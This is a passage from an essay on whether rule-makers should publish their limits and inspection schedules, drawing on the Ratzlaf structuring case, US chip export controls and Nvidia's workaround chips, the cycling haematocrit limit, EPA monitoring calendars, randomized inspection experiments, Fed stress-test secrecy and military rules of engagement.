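Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that nobody could commit this offence without knowing that the law regulates large cash transactions, so offenders had all the warning they needed. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Congress sided with him within nine months and deleted the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams explains in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* dates the change to 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and split the money to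 avoid it.

This second rule works only because the first is public. People can't split deposits in order to stay under a figure they don't know, so if the threshold were secret, prosecutors would have no such purpose to prove. Keeping it secret would also have been impractical, because bank clerks and casino cashiers all over the country have to know the figure to file the reports, and in Ratzlaf's case they told him what it was.

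A customer with something to hide could once safely deposit $9,500. Now a series of such deposits is evidence of a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. The government never claimed that Ratzlaf had got his cash illegally. A customer can still try smaller and less regular deposits, but these take longer. The change in the law also exposes people like the shop owner to prosecution. The government's lawyers accepted in court that prosecutors could charge her under the reading Congress later adopted.

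When people split deposits to escape a report, the restriction fails because the Treasury loses the information it wanted. Blackmun called the evasion before 1986 rampant, but neither opinion includes figures on splitting before or after Congress banned it.

### Chips made to fit the export rules

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China, partly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met two conditions:

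- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more.

The multiplication accounts for chips doing short operations faster than long ones. A chip scores 4,800 whether it does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Officials use the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an exporter can work out a chip's status from the same documents. The Bureau said it would, by default, refuse licence applications for most chips over the limits.

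Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a designer could escape the rule by failing either one. Nvidia's A100, at the time a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 on processing and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In early November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the faster H100, followed in March 2023.

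The Bureau had anticipated that a chipmaker might limit the data rate with a software lock that the customer could remove, so its rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate. But the data rate was a loose proxy, in Cofone and Strandburg's terms, for what a chip could contribute to military AI, and Nvidia could lower it without changing the chip's processing.

The Bureau rewrote the limits on 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after the first version. It dropped the data rate, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. It kept the processing score under the name "total processing performance" and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The new figures, as law firms and the trade press reported them in Mondaq and Export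 Compliance Daily, define two groups of controlled chips. A chip belongs to a group if it fits either of that group's rows:

| Group | Total processing performance | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed explains in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* that the density test stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip that scores 4,800 on an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer splits the design into three chips, each scores 1,600 on about 267 square millimetres, so the density is still 6 and the rule still applies. To lower the density, the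 manufacturer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs money. The test does not cover chips that score below 1,600, but a buyer then needs more of them and has to make them work together.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit just under the limits. Within a month of the 2023 rule, reports described a new chip for China, the H20. It scores 2,368, against the table's limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. But the new limits took away much more processing performance than the old ones. The A800 had kept all of the A100's, while the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. The limits didn't measure memory speed, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which is useful for running finished AI models.

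In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence for the H20, although the chip was below the published limits. It relented later that year. In January 2026 the Bureau also stopped presuming that it would deny applications for some much faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case. For these faster chips, the published limits determined whether an exporter had to apply for a licence, but approval depended on policy, which had changed more often than the limits.

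The Bureau could hardly have kept its limits secret. Exporters had the exact text, yet they had sent in more than 100 questions by the time Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, held a public briefing six days after the rule came out. If the limit had been secret, manufacturers would have had to apply for a licence for every chip that might exceed it. They would have learned something about the limit from each answer, and a refusal carries no penalty. A company the size of Nvidia, with its many products, would soon have worked out the limit.

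Whether the A800 was a failure depends on the purpose of the 2022 limits. The Bureau chose to leave weaker chips largely unrestricted, and a company that sells what the rules allow is complying with them. But in 2023 the Bureau explained, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that it had to restrict chips below the old limits because they were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. By its own account, then, the first limits had no safety margin. The H20 is a less clear case, because the second limits did force Nvidia to give up most of the processing power that officials had decided to measure.

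### Doping up to 50%

Haematocrit is the share of a person's blood that consists of red cells. Red cells carry oxygen, so having more of them helps endurance athletes. The drug EPO, a manufactured version of a natural hormone, makes the body produce more of them, and by the mid-1990s many professional cyclists were using it. The sport had banned EPO, but laboratories could not tell it from the natural hormone. The drug was also dangerous, because too many red cells thicken the blood and can make it clot.

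In 1997 the International Cycling Union (UCI) stopped trying to prove EPO use and set a limit on haematocrit instead. A man above 50% or a woman above 47% had to stay out of competition for about two weeks. The UCI presented this as a health check and did not treat a high reading as proof of doping.

Saugy, who led the UCI's early blood studies, and Leuenberger (2020) describe in *Antidoping* how officials chose the 50% limit. About 95% of healthy men are below 50%, and some teams argued for 53%, which would include 99%. Officials allowed one percentage point for measurement error, so they stopped a man only if he was above 51%. According to *Doping and anti-doping in cycling*, team doctors chose the limit by a show of hands. Both accounts can be true if the doctors voted on figures taken from population data.

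Most teams already owned a centrifuge, the machine that measures haematocrit. In 1998 Saugy's colleagues found a more advanced blood analyser in one team's hotel conference room. The team doctors told them that all the major teams had bought the same model as the UCI's so their readings would match the official ones. One former rider, whose natural level was between 43% and 45%, later described testing himself after taking EPO to make sure he stayed under 50%. Riders whose level was too high could dilute their blood with salt water.

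The cyclists at the 50% limit had raised their hematocrit to reach it, whereas most of the drivers at 56 in the earlier example had slowed down. The limit was also unfair, because a cyclist with a natural level of 43% could use EPO to add seven points, while a rival with a natural level of 49% could add only one. According to Cyclingnews' *From Festina to the biological passport*, riders treated 50% as a target and told themselves that anyone below it wasn't doping.

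Saugy and his colleagues tested 146 riders at the 1999 Tour de Suisse and found that haematocrit values in some teams were unusually close together, which looks like bunching. But Saugy and Leuenberger don't say how many riders were just below the limit, and they had no readings from undoped professionals to compare the spread with.

The UCI had expected some of this. In August 1998 its medical official Leon Schattenberg wrote to the riders to explain the checks. One advantage he listed was that the abuse of undetectable drugs "will remain limited to the stipulated health limits" (Schattenberg 1998, *Leon Schattenberg's letter to cyclists circa 1998*). He denied that this legalised EPO and said there was no other solution. The limit therefore worked as a health measure if riders stayed just under it, but it did not catch those who doped and measured the dose carefully. *Doping and anti-doping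 in cycling* reports anecdotes of haematocrit values as high as 60%, and credits the rule with curbing the worst excesses.

Keeping the limit secret would have defeated its health purpose, since riders can't stay under a limit they don't know. The riders would probably also have rejected a secret limit. In 1996 their association's lawyer stopped a blood study at another race because nobody had asked for the riders' consent, and the researchers had to destroy the samples. A team doctor with an analyser at the hotel could also soon have narrowed the limit down by testing riders and seeing who was stopped and who was allowed to start.

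The UCI stopped relying on the 50% limit in stages. In 2001 it began using a urine test that could detect injected EPO, and it chose which riders to test by counting their reticulocytes, young red cells that EPO increases. By 2003 the counts had fallen to low levels, which Saugy and Leuenberger read as a sign that riders had switched to blood transfusions and very small doses of EPO.

In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, which compares each rider's blood with the same rider's earlier samples. If a man's readings have always been between 42% and 45%, a sudden 49% would stand out in the passport, even though it would be legal under the old limit. A reading of 51% would not be suspicious in a man who has always been at that level. Comparing riders with their own earlier samples matters because 3.9% of men who aren't athletes and 10.4% of elite male rowers are naturally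 above 51%, according to research that *Athlete biological passport* (2024) cites. The passport also tracks several markers, including reticulocytes, so a rider who corrects one may disturb another.

In the passport's first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs, and in 20 of those cases an abnormal profile had prompted the test. The passport grew out of the older checks. *The Health Tests* (verbruggen.ch), a page on the website of Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president in 1997, defends the haematocrit limit as an interim measure that helped officials decide whom to test.

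### Repairing a public line

The simplest fix is to widen the margin by moving the limit. If the Treasury lowered its threshold from $10,000 to $3,000, someone with $100,000 to hide would need 34 deposits instead of 11. But banks would also have to report every honest customer who deposited $4,000 in cash. Similarly, a haematocrit limit of 45% would have kept many undoped riders out of races. In 2023 the Bureau introduced a less burdensome margin. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters must notify the government before selling certain chips just below the main limits, which lets officials review them without banning them all.

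Changing a limit does little if people can easily adjust the quantity it measures. If the Bureau had lowered its data-rate limit from 600 to 300 gigabytes per second, Nvidia could have slowed the A800's link again. Performance density and the biological passport are better measures because a manufacturer or rider has to give up more of the forbidden advantage to satisfy them. They also require more information, such as the area of each chip or years of blood samples. People still look for what the new measures leave out, as Nvidia did with fast memory and riders did with small doses.

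A rule against deliberate avoidance suits cash because few people need to split a large sum into many deposits, and bank records show the pattern. Such a rule would make little sense for chips, because the government published its limits so that companies would know what they could sell, and Nvidia openly designed chips to meet them. Punishing Nvidia for this would leave it unsure whether it could lawfully sell any weaker chip. In cycling, EPO was already banned and officials couldn't detect it, so a separate ban on doping up to the 50% limit would have added nothing.

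Official discretion can deal with cases where a numerical limit gives the wrong result. Cyclists with naturally high haematocrit could get a certificate after a university hospital examined them and an independent commission checked the file. Discretion also leaves designers without a fixed target. But it makes a published limit much less useful to people who want to comply. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, then found that it needed permission to sell the chip.

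Officials in cross-country skiing left a public limit unchanged and still caught athletes who had found a way around it. The International Ski Federation had set a maximum for haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and some skiers used a drug called HES to dilute their blood and stay under it. The International Olympic Committee banned HES in January 2000, and a laboratory in Cologne developed a urine test for it. The laboratory published the method in a scientific journal but did little to publicise it. According to Saugy and Leuenberger, the skiers knew about neither the ban nor the test. Six members of the Finnish team tested positive at the world championships in Lahti in February 2001.

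## Does it help to hide when and where compliance is checked?

The Finnish skiers knew the haemoglobin limit but didn't know about the test that caught them. Many rule-makers deliberately create the same situation by publishing the limit and hiding when, where or how they check for breaches.

Even an authority that cares only about deterrence will sometimes do better to announce its checks. If the police have too few patrols, for example, drivers who don't know where the patrols are will speed everywhere. Announcing the locations would at least slow drivers down near the patrols.

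### Spreading a fixed number of patrols

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the example of speeding drivers to study whether pupils should know exactly what a test will cover. Suppose two police cars patrol a ten-mile road. Each watches one mile and catches everyone who speeds there, and the fine is 100.

Say the police have two patrol cars for a ten-mile road, and each car covers one mile and fines speeding drivers 100. If the police place the cars at random and hide them, each mile has a two-in-ten chance of a patrol, so speeding costs a driver 20 per mile on average. If they announce the two locations, speeding costs 100 on each of those miles and nothing on the other eight. A driver who speeds the whole way would pay 200 on average in either case, but hiding the cars spreads the threat over the whole road instead of concentrating it on two miles.

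If speeding is worth 30 a mile to every driver, an expected fine of 20 a mile deters nobody, so with hidden cars everyone speeds on all ten miles. Announcing the sites stops speeding on two of those miles. But if speeding is worth 15 a mile, hidden cars deter everyone along the whole road, and announcing the sites only leads drivers to speed on the eight miles without cars.

Now let there be *k* cars on *n* miles, a fine of *F*, and a gain of *v* from speeding on each mile. Hiding the cars is better when

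*v* < *kF* / *n*,

because the average threat is then enough to protect the whole road. When *v* is larger than this but still below *F*, hiding protects nothing and announcing protects *k* miles. When *v* is above *F*, neither policy deters anyone.

Lazear applied the same reasoning to learning. A pupil who finds studying hard won't cover a whole syllabus when each topic has only a small chance of being tested, so the school should tell her exactly what the test requires. She will then learn that material. A pupil who learns easily will study everything to be safe, and would study less if she knew the questions.

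The result is all or nothing because every driver in the example gains the same amount from speeding. If gains vary, hidden cars deter some drivers on every mile, while announced cars deter all drivers on a few miles. If half the drivers gain 15 and half gain 30, hiding the cars stops half of the speeding and announcing them stops a fifth. As long as nobody gains more than 100, hiding is better whenever more than a fifth of drivers gain less than 20. If gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a fifth of drivers gain less than 20, and the two policies prevent the same amount of speeding.

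The police can also announce part of what they know, as the decision-maker did in the model by Cohen and colleagues. They might say only that both cars are somewhere on a particular six-mile stretch. The expected fine there is 200 divided by six, or about 33 a mile, which is just enough to deter a driver who gains 30.

| Gain from speeding, per mile | Miles protected if both cars are hidden | If the police name a six-mile stretch | If they announce both sites |
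| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When drivers gain 30, naming the stretch protects three times as much road as announcing both sites. The police should make the stretch as long as they can while keeping the expected fine above the drivers' gain. They can concentrate patrols in time as well as in space. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly timed periods of especially heavy surveillance.

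### What drivers have to believe

In these examples drivers know how many cars are out but can't tell where they are. Hiding the cars can fail if either condition changes. Suppose speeding is worth 15 a mile and two cars are hidden, but drivers think there is only one. They expect a fine of 10 a mile and speed everywhere, although two cars would have deterred them if they had known about both. The police could correct this by announcing the number of cars and keeping the sites secret. The random airport checkpoints described earlier work the same way.

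A mistake in the other direction helps the police. If speeding is worth 30 and drivers think four patrol cars are out, they expect a fine of 40 a mile and slow down along the whole road. The effect lasts until they notice how rarely they see one.

Drivers can also learn the sites without any announcement, either by warning one another or because the police park in the same places every week. Once everybody knows where a patrol is, it has the same effect as an announced one, so hiding a patrol works only if the police keep moving it unpredictably. That takes more resources than following a routine, and is worthwhile only if people do learn routines and exploit them.

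(The examples also treat every mile as equally dangerous. If most of the deaths happen on two miles beside a school, announcing that both cars are there may save more lives than any secret arrangement.)

### Checks on a public calendar

Air-pollution monitoring in the United States shows what people do when they know the dates of checks in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on airborne particles and measures particle levels at more than 1,200 sites. At many of these, staff have to collect a filter and send it to a laboratory. In 1993, the agency estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled daily. Many sites therefore sample every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the sampling dates before each year begins.

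Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite crosses the country every morning and records how much sunlight airborne particles scatter and absorb, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

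It is hard to think of another cause that follows a six-day cycle, and Zou ruled out several possibilities. The gap did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the same six-day calendar but have no legal limit to enforce. When 490 of the EPA network's six-day sites shut down, the gap around them disappeared, because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on other days.

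This last finding suggests that polluters were cutting back for the monitor rather than moving their pollution to other days. They did so mainly when their county risked breaking the EPA's limits. A county that breaks them faces tougher rules for its factories and can lose federal road money. The gap was above 7% when a county's average for the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, which was the long-term legal limit. There was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean.

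Zou thinks local governments probably helped coordinate the cuts, since a factory seldom knows last month's readings and has little reason to act alone. When cities and states expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

In Lazear's terms, the public calendar protects one day in six. It also distorts the readings the EPA uses to find out how dirty the air is. Suppose a county records exactly 15 micrograms, the limit, on its monitored days and the air is 7% dirtier on the others. Its true average is then almost 15.9, but the official record shows 15. The gap was 7% only in the worst periods, so this example exaggerates the error in a typical county's average.

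Zou's comparison shows that people used the calendar, but not how much cleaner the air would have been with a secret schedule, because every site in the study had a public one. If the chance of sampling on any given day were too low to worry about, a secret schedule might end the pollution cuts on monitored days without causing any on other days, which would make the record more accurate but the air slightly worse.

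More frequent checks appear to help. At sites that took samples every third day, the gap was below 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the EPA tends to choose frequent sampling for more polluted places, so the difference may have other causes. A random schedule would be awkward to run because the filters need fieldwork and laboratory time. The agency could draw random dates for the whole year and send them to local staff in advance, but Zou doubts that local governments would keep them secret from polluters.

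Local staff may also be able to influence the record by switching off the monitor, and hiding the schedule does not prevent that. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns at suspicious times and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas with a pattern that suggests strategy.

### Regular and random visits compared

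Measuring what unpredictability adds requires comparing two groups that receive the same number of checks, one on a regular schedule and the other at random. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) made this comparison with Chile's fisheries agency in *Slippery Fish*. Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. Most people buy hake at outdoor markets, and vendors rotate among several of these as a group, usually visiting each twice a week. A vendor who notices that inspectors always come to the Wednesday market can sell his hake at the Friday one.

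The experiment in September 2015 covered 106 of these groups. The agency sent inspectors to 83 of them, and anyone caught with hake faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. For 39 groups the inspectors kept to a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine. For the other 44, the researchers drew the days at random each week without changing the number of visits. Trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers then tried to buy hake on about 900 visits.

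Random visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points compared with groups that had no inspections. Regular visits reduced it by 6.0 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. If predictability made no difference, a difference this large between the two schedules would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The shoppers could record whether a stall would sell hake but not how much it sold. About half of the markets were in places where the agency had also campaigned to discourage customers from buying hake, so the figures are averages over places with and without the campaign.

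Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, who had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol, ran a larger experiment with drink-driving checkpoints. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. The 223 police stations in the study took part in 2010 or 2011. Each station's chief picked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then set up checkpoints only on the best road and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Others moved between the three roads on random days, and a control group held no checkpoints. The researchers also varied, separately from the choice of roads, whether stations with checkpoints ran one, two or three a week.

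Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. (The abstract reports these figures for the rotating checkpoints alone, but the main text reports them for fixed and rotating checkpoints combined.) Where the checkpoints rotated, night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36%, although the estimate for deaths is imprecise. The fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

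| | Chilean fish markets | Rajasthan checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable checks | same days every week | one road, usually the same weekday |
| Unpredictable checks | random days | three roads, random days |
| Number of checks | same weekly number under both | assigned separately from the choice of roads |
| Effect of predictable checks | 6.0 points fewer stalls selling hake (could be chance) | small fall in night accidents (could be chance) |
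| Effect of unpredictable checks | 19.2 points fewer | night accidents down 35% |

The Chilean experiment is the better evidence about predictability, because its two schedules differed mainly in their timing. In Rajasthan the rotating checkpoints were harder to predict, but they also covered three roads instead of one, so some of their advantage may come from leaving drivers no good alternative route. To separate the two effects, the police would have needed another group of stations that rotated among the three roads on a timetable drivers could learn.

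Drivers adapted quickly to the fixed checkpoints. The more often the police checked the same road, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night, which didn't happen where the checkpoints rotated. But drivers seem to have been unsure that the police would stay on one road. After the campaign, every station was supposed to hold a final check on its second-best road. Where the police had previously checked only the best road, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers on the second-best one than the control stations did, though this effect lasted only about 39 days. Where the checkpoints had rotated, the reduction was 63%.

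The authorities did not publish the schedule in either experiment, so vendors and drivers had to work it out by being inspected or seeing a checkpoint. A published schedule would presumably be at least as easy to exploit, but the experiments measure what happens when people can learn a pattern, which isn't quite the same as being told it. Publishing the schedule would most change the behavior of the people who are slowest to notice the pattern themselves.

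### What people learn from each check

Besides learning the inspection schedule, fish vendors found ways to disguise illegal sales. Some kept their hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it only to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed that fishermen had caught it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine these vendors, although many of the vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. The inspections reduced the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

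Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model the vendor as comparing the gain from selling with the fine he expects. Suppose a day's hake is worth 60 dollars, the fine is 200 dollars, and he thinks there is a 40% chance of an inspection. If he sells openly, his expected fine is 80 dollars, so he loses 20 dollars on average. If he hides the fish, he loses 10 dollars' worth of trade, but inspectors find it only half the time. His expected fine falls to 40 dollars, so he makes 10 dollars on average and keeps selling.

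In the model, each inspection leads vendors to expect more inspections, which discourages them from selling, but vendors also learn where inspectors fail to look, which makes hiding the fish more effective. More frequent inspections can therefore backfire for a time, until the higher risk outweighs what vendors have learned. The model also reproduces Lazear's condition. In the long run, an agency with plenty of inspectors should divide its visits evenly between two markets, while one with few inspectors should concentrate on one market and accept that vendors will sell in the other.

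The experiment only weakly supports the prediction about frequency. Groups inspected once a week reduced their sales by 16.2 points, and those inspected several times a week by 7.0. A difference this large would arise by chance 28% of the time, so the result is compatible with frequency making no difference. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak nevertheless present it as evidence that an agency can do better by holding back some of its effort.

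Random timing doesn't stop people from learning how inspectors search. To prevent this, the agency would have to vary the search itself, for example by opening coolers on some visits, or close the loophole by fining people who sell frozen hake. It could also try to reduce demand. The campaign aimed at customers cut sales by about 13 points on its own, roughly as much as inspections did, and gave vendors no schedule to learn. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign.

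Announcing a crackdown can help even when the police hide the checkpoints. The Rajasthan police considered announcing their campaign but didn't, so Banerjee and colleagues used the experiment's data to estimate drivers' beliefs and simulate the effect of an announcement. In the simulation, each station can run 20 checkpoints. Without an announcement, the best plan spreads them over about 100 days, with eight on the most popular road and twelve split between the other two, and reduces drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign raises the reduction to 72%, because drivers otherwise carry on as usual until they come across a checkpoint.

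The best plan is very different if drivers already know the police's general strategy. The simulated police then hold all 20 checkpoints within 20 days, with 90% of them on the most popular road, and drunk driving falls by 97%. The other 10% are necessary because drivers would otherwise learn that the remaining roads were safe. Drivers who know the strategy stay sober for longer after seeing one checkpoint because they expect the crackdown to continue. No police force has tested these figures. They depend on the model's account of how drivers learn, which the researchers fitted to a place where drink-driving checks were almost unknown.

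### Hiding how the check works

An authority can announce when it will check compliance and still hide the method. The US Federal Reserve has done this with its stress tests, which estimate how much the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. It publishes the hypothetical recession, including the fall in house prices and the rise in unemployment, but for years it withheld much of the detail of the models that convert these figures into losses. Since 2020, the results have helped to set each bank's capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money it must have available to absorb losses.

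In 2019 the Federal Reserve agreed to reveal more about the models it uses in bank stress tests, but gave two reasons for not revealing everything. Banks might change their holdings in ways that improved their test results without making them safer. They might also copy the official models instead of developing their own, so that all of them would overlook the same risks.

The first problem could arise if two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a real recession, but the official model predicts 4% for one and 8% for the other. A bank that knows this could move $10 billion from the second kind to the first. Its predicted losses would fall by $400 million, while its real risk would stay the same.

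Secrecy also has a drawback, which Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank that doesn't know how the model will treat a loan may not make it, even if the loan would be good for the economy, because it fears failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be best, for instance when banks are keen to take risks or when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much banks game the test or how much lending they give up.

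Banks had long complained that their stress test results changed from year to year in ways they couldn't predict or check. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on the test's models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed's board proposed to publish the models each year and to invite comments on important changes before using them. Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led bank supervision, voted against the proposal. He objected that banks would adjust their holdings to suit the models and end up with less capital, and that a long public procedure would make it harder to update the test when new risks appeared.

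In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. It had already released detailed descriptions of those models with the proposal, so banks could study them whatever the Board decided. To make the test unpredictable again, the Board would have to build new models and keep them secret, which the proposed procedure would not allow.

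## What happened when military limits were kept secret, and when they were published?

The Federal Reserve worries that banks will use its models to look safer than they are. Armies similarly worry that attackers will exploit their rules of engagement, like the attacker in the earlier example who waits just beyond the sentries' line.

Armies publish general principles and classify the details. Anyone can work out from the Geneva Conventions that American soldiers may not shoot an unarmed farmer, but how sure a soldier must be that a man is armed, and who has to approve an air strike on a house, are kept secret. The usual reason, according to the New York Times' *Mattis Discloses Part of Afghanistan Battle Plan* (2017), is to stop the enemy from taking advantage of the limits.

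The difficulty is that soldiers apply the rules in front of the enemy.

### Limits that opponents learned by watching

During Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, President Johnson's government kept its pilots away from much of the most valuable territory. According to Wayne Thompson's *To Hanoi and Back* (2000), the US Air Force's official history of the air war over the North, pilots needed special permission to attack anything within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong, the main port. The rules were even tighter close to the two cities, and a buffer zone 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border. The detailed rules stayed classified until 1985, when Senator Barry Goldwater made them public.

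North Vietnam's commanders could work out the limits without seeing the written rules, because after months of raids they could mark on a map where bombs fell and where they didn't. Unlike a driver who risks a fine each time he tests which speed is enforced, they learned from attacks that the Americans were going to make anyway. American air commanders complained that trains could wait in the buffer zone for darkness or bad weather, and that enemy fighters could land at airfields American pilots weren't allowed to bomb. The Americans didn't attack any of the main fighter bases until April 1967, more than two years into the campaign.

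But an inferred limit is less reliable than a published one. North Vietnam couldn't tell a forbidden target from one the Americans hadn't attacked yet, and Washington could approve an exception at any time. In June 1966 it approved attacks on the large fuel depots near Hanoi and Haiphong. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's history of the war, North Vietnam had already begun to spread its fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, so the attacks did little to slow its operations. If the United States had made a believable public promise not to attack the depots, North Vietnam might have kept its fuel there.

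On 31 March 1968, President Johnson announced that the United States would stop bombing North Vietnam except in the area north of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams, where an enemy build-up threatened allied troops. He didn't say exactly where that area ended. His orders set the limit at the 20th parallel, about 200 miles north of the zone. When American planes attacked near Thanh Hoa, just south of the parallel, American critics accused him of misleading the country, and their pressure led officials to disclose the line. Within days he moved the enforced line south to the 19th parallel without announcing the change.

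In Afghanistan, the secret limits covered how people behaved as well as where they were. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of NATO's forces there, tightened the rules on the use of force in 2009 after public outrage over civilian deaths. In February 2010, about 15,000 troops began an attack on Marjah, a Taliban stronghold in Helmand province. On the third day, the Associated Press reported that the details of the rules were classified to keep insurgents from reading them, but that American troops thought the Taliban knew the rules well.

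The troops said that if a man came out of a Taliban hideout after shooting started, they couldn't fire at him unless he was carrying a weapon or they had personally watched him drop one. A gunman could therefore shoot at them, put down his rifle and walk out, possibly towards another store of weapons. "They're using our rules of engagement against us," said Lance Corporal Travis Anderson, whose platoon had repeatedly seen men drop guns into ditches and walk away among civilians. An Afghan colonel said that militants in the nearby district of Nad Ali had hidden their weapons and disappeared into a village, and that his men had neither killed nor arrested them.

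The Taliban could have learned such a rule without stealing a document, because a fighter who walked away unarmed and survived could tell the others. But AP added that it was unclear how often this had happened, and the troops were inferring what the Taliban knew from its behavior. Guerrillas have long hidden among civilians, whatever rules their opponents follow. A fighter who knew only that Americans tried not to kill civilians would already have had a good reason to put down his rifle.

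### The cost of a rule and the cost of its being known

The troops at Marjah complained about both the rule and the enemy's knowledge of it, and the two can hamper soldiers to very different degrees. Suppose that 100 gunmen leave compounds after a fight, 20 of them unarmed for reasons unrelated to the rule. Soldiers can hit 60% of the people they are allowed to shoot at. Once the gunmen learn the rule, another 50 leave their weapons behind.

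| Situation | Gunmen who leave armed | Gunmen the soldiers hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 80 | 60 |
| A rule the gunmen don't know | 80 | 48 |
| A rule the gunmen know | 30 | 18 |

With these invented numbers, the rule itself lets 12 gunmen escape and knowledge of it lets another 30 escape. But suppose 60 would have left unarmed anyway and only 5 more do after learning the rule. Then the rule lets 36 escape, and knowledge of it only 3. In both cases, the soldiers just see men they believe to be Taliban walking away unarmed.

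Escapes are an argument for secrecy only when the enemy got away because they knew the rules. The other escapes happen because soldiers hold their fire when a person may be a civilian, and these would happen even if the rules never leaked.

The same distinction applies to the claim that restrictive rules cost soldiers' lives. Marines under heavy fire in Marjah said they couldn't count on quick air support. In one case, helicopters fired missiles 90 minutes after troops asked for help, because it took that long to identify the gunmen. A delay like that endangers soldiers even if the enemy knows nothing about the rule. An enemy who knows the rule adds to the danger only by using that knowledge, for example by firing from places where gunmen take longer to identify.

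The rules may have made individual fights more dangerous, but nobody could use national totals to separate that effect from the effects of the larger war. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, while the number of American troops there roughly tripled and many of them were attacking places the Taliban had held for years.

There is better evidence that restraint spared civilians. A United Nations report cited by AP counted 2,412 Afghan civilian deaths in 2009, the most in any year of the war up to then. But deaths attributed to allied troops fell by nearly 30%, and the report credited McChrystal's new rules, although they had been in force for only part of the year.

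Fewer civilian deaths may also have meant fewer attacks on the troops. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a typical incident in which coalition forces killed Afghan civilians led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. This supports the commanders' argument that killing civilians creates insurgents. It is evidence about whether the restriction was worthwhile, but not about whether the Taliban's knowledge of it did any harm.

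To measure that harm, a researcher would have to compare times or places where the rule was the same but the insurgents' knowledge of it differed. For example, the researcher could compare the first weeks after a secret rule change with the months that followed, when insurgents had had time to notice. But soldiers also get used to a new rule over those months, so their own behaviour might explain the difference. The troops' accounts and the casualty figures don't include this comparison.

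### Publishing the rule and hiding the exceptions

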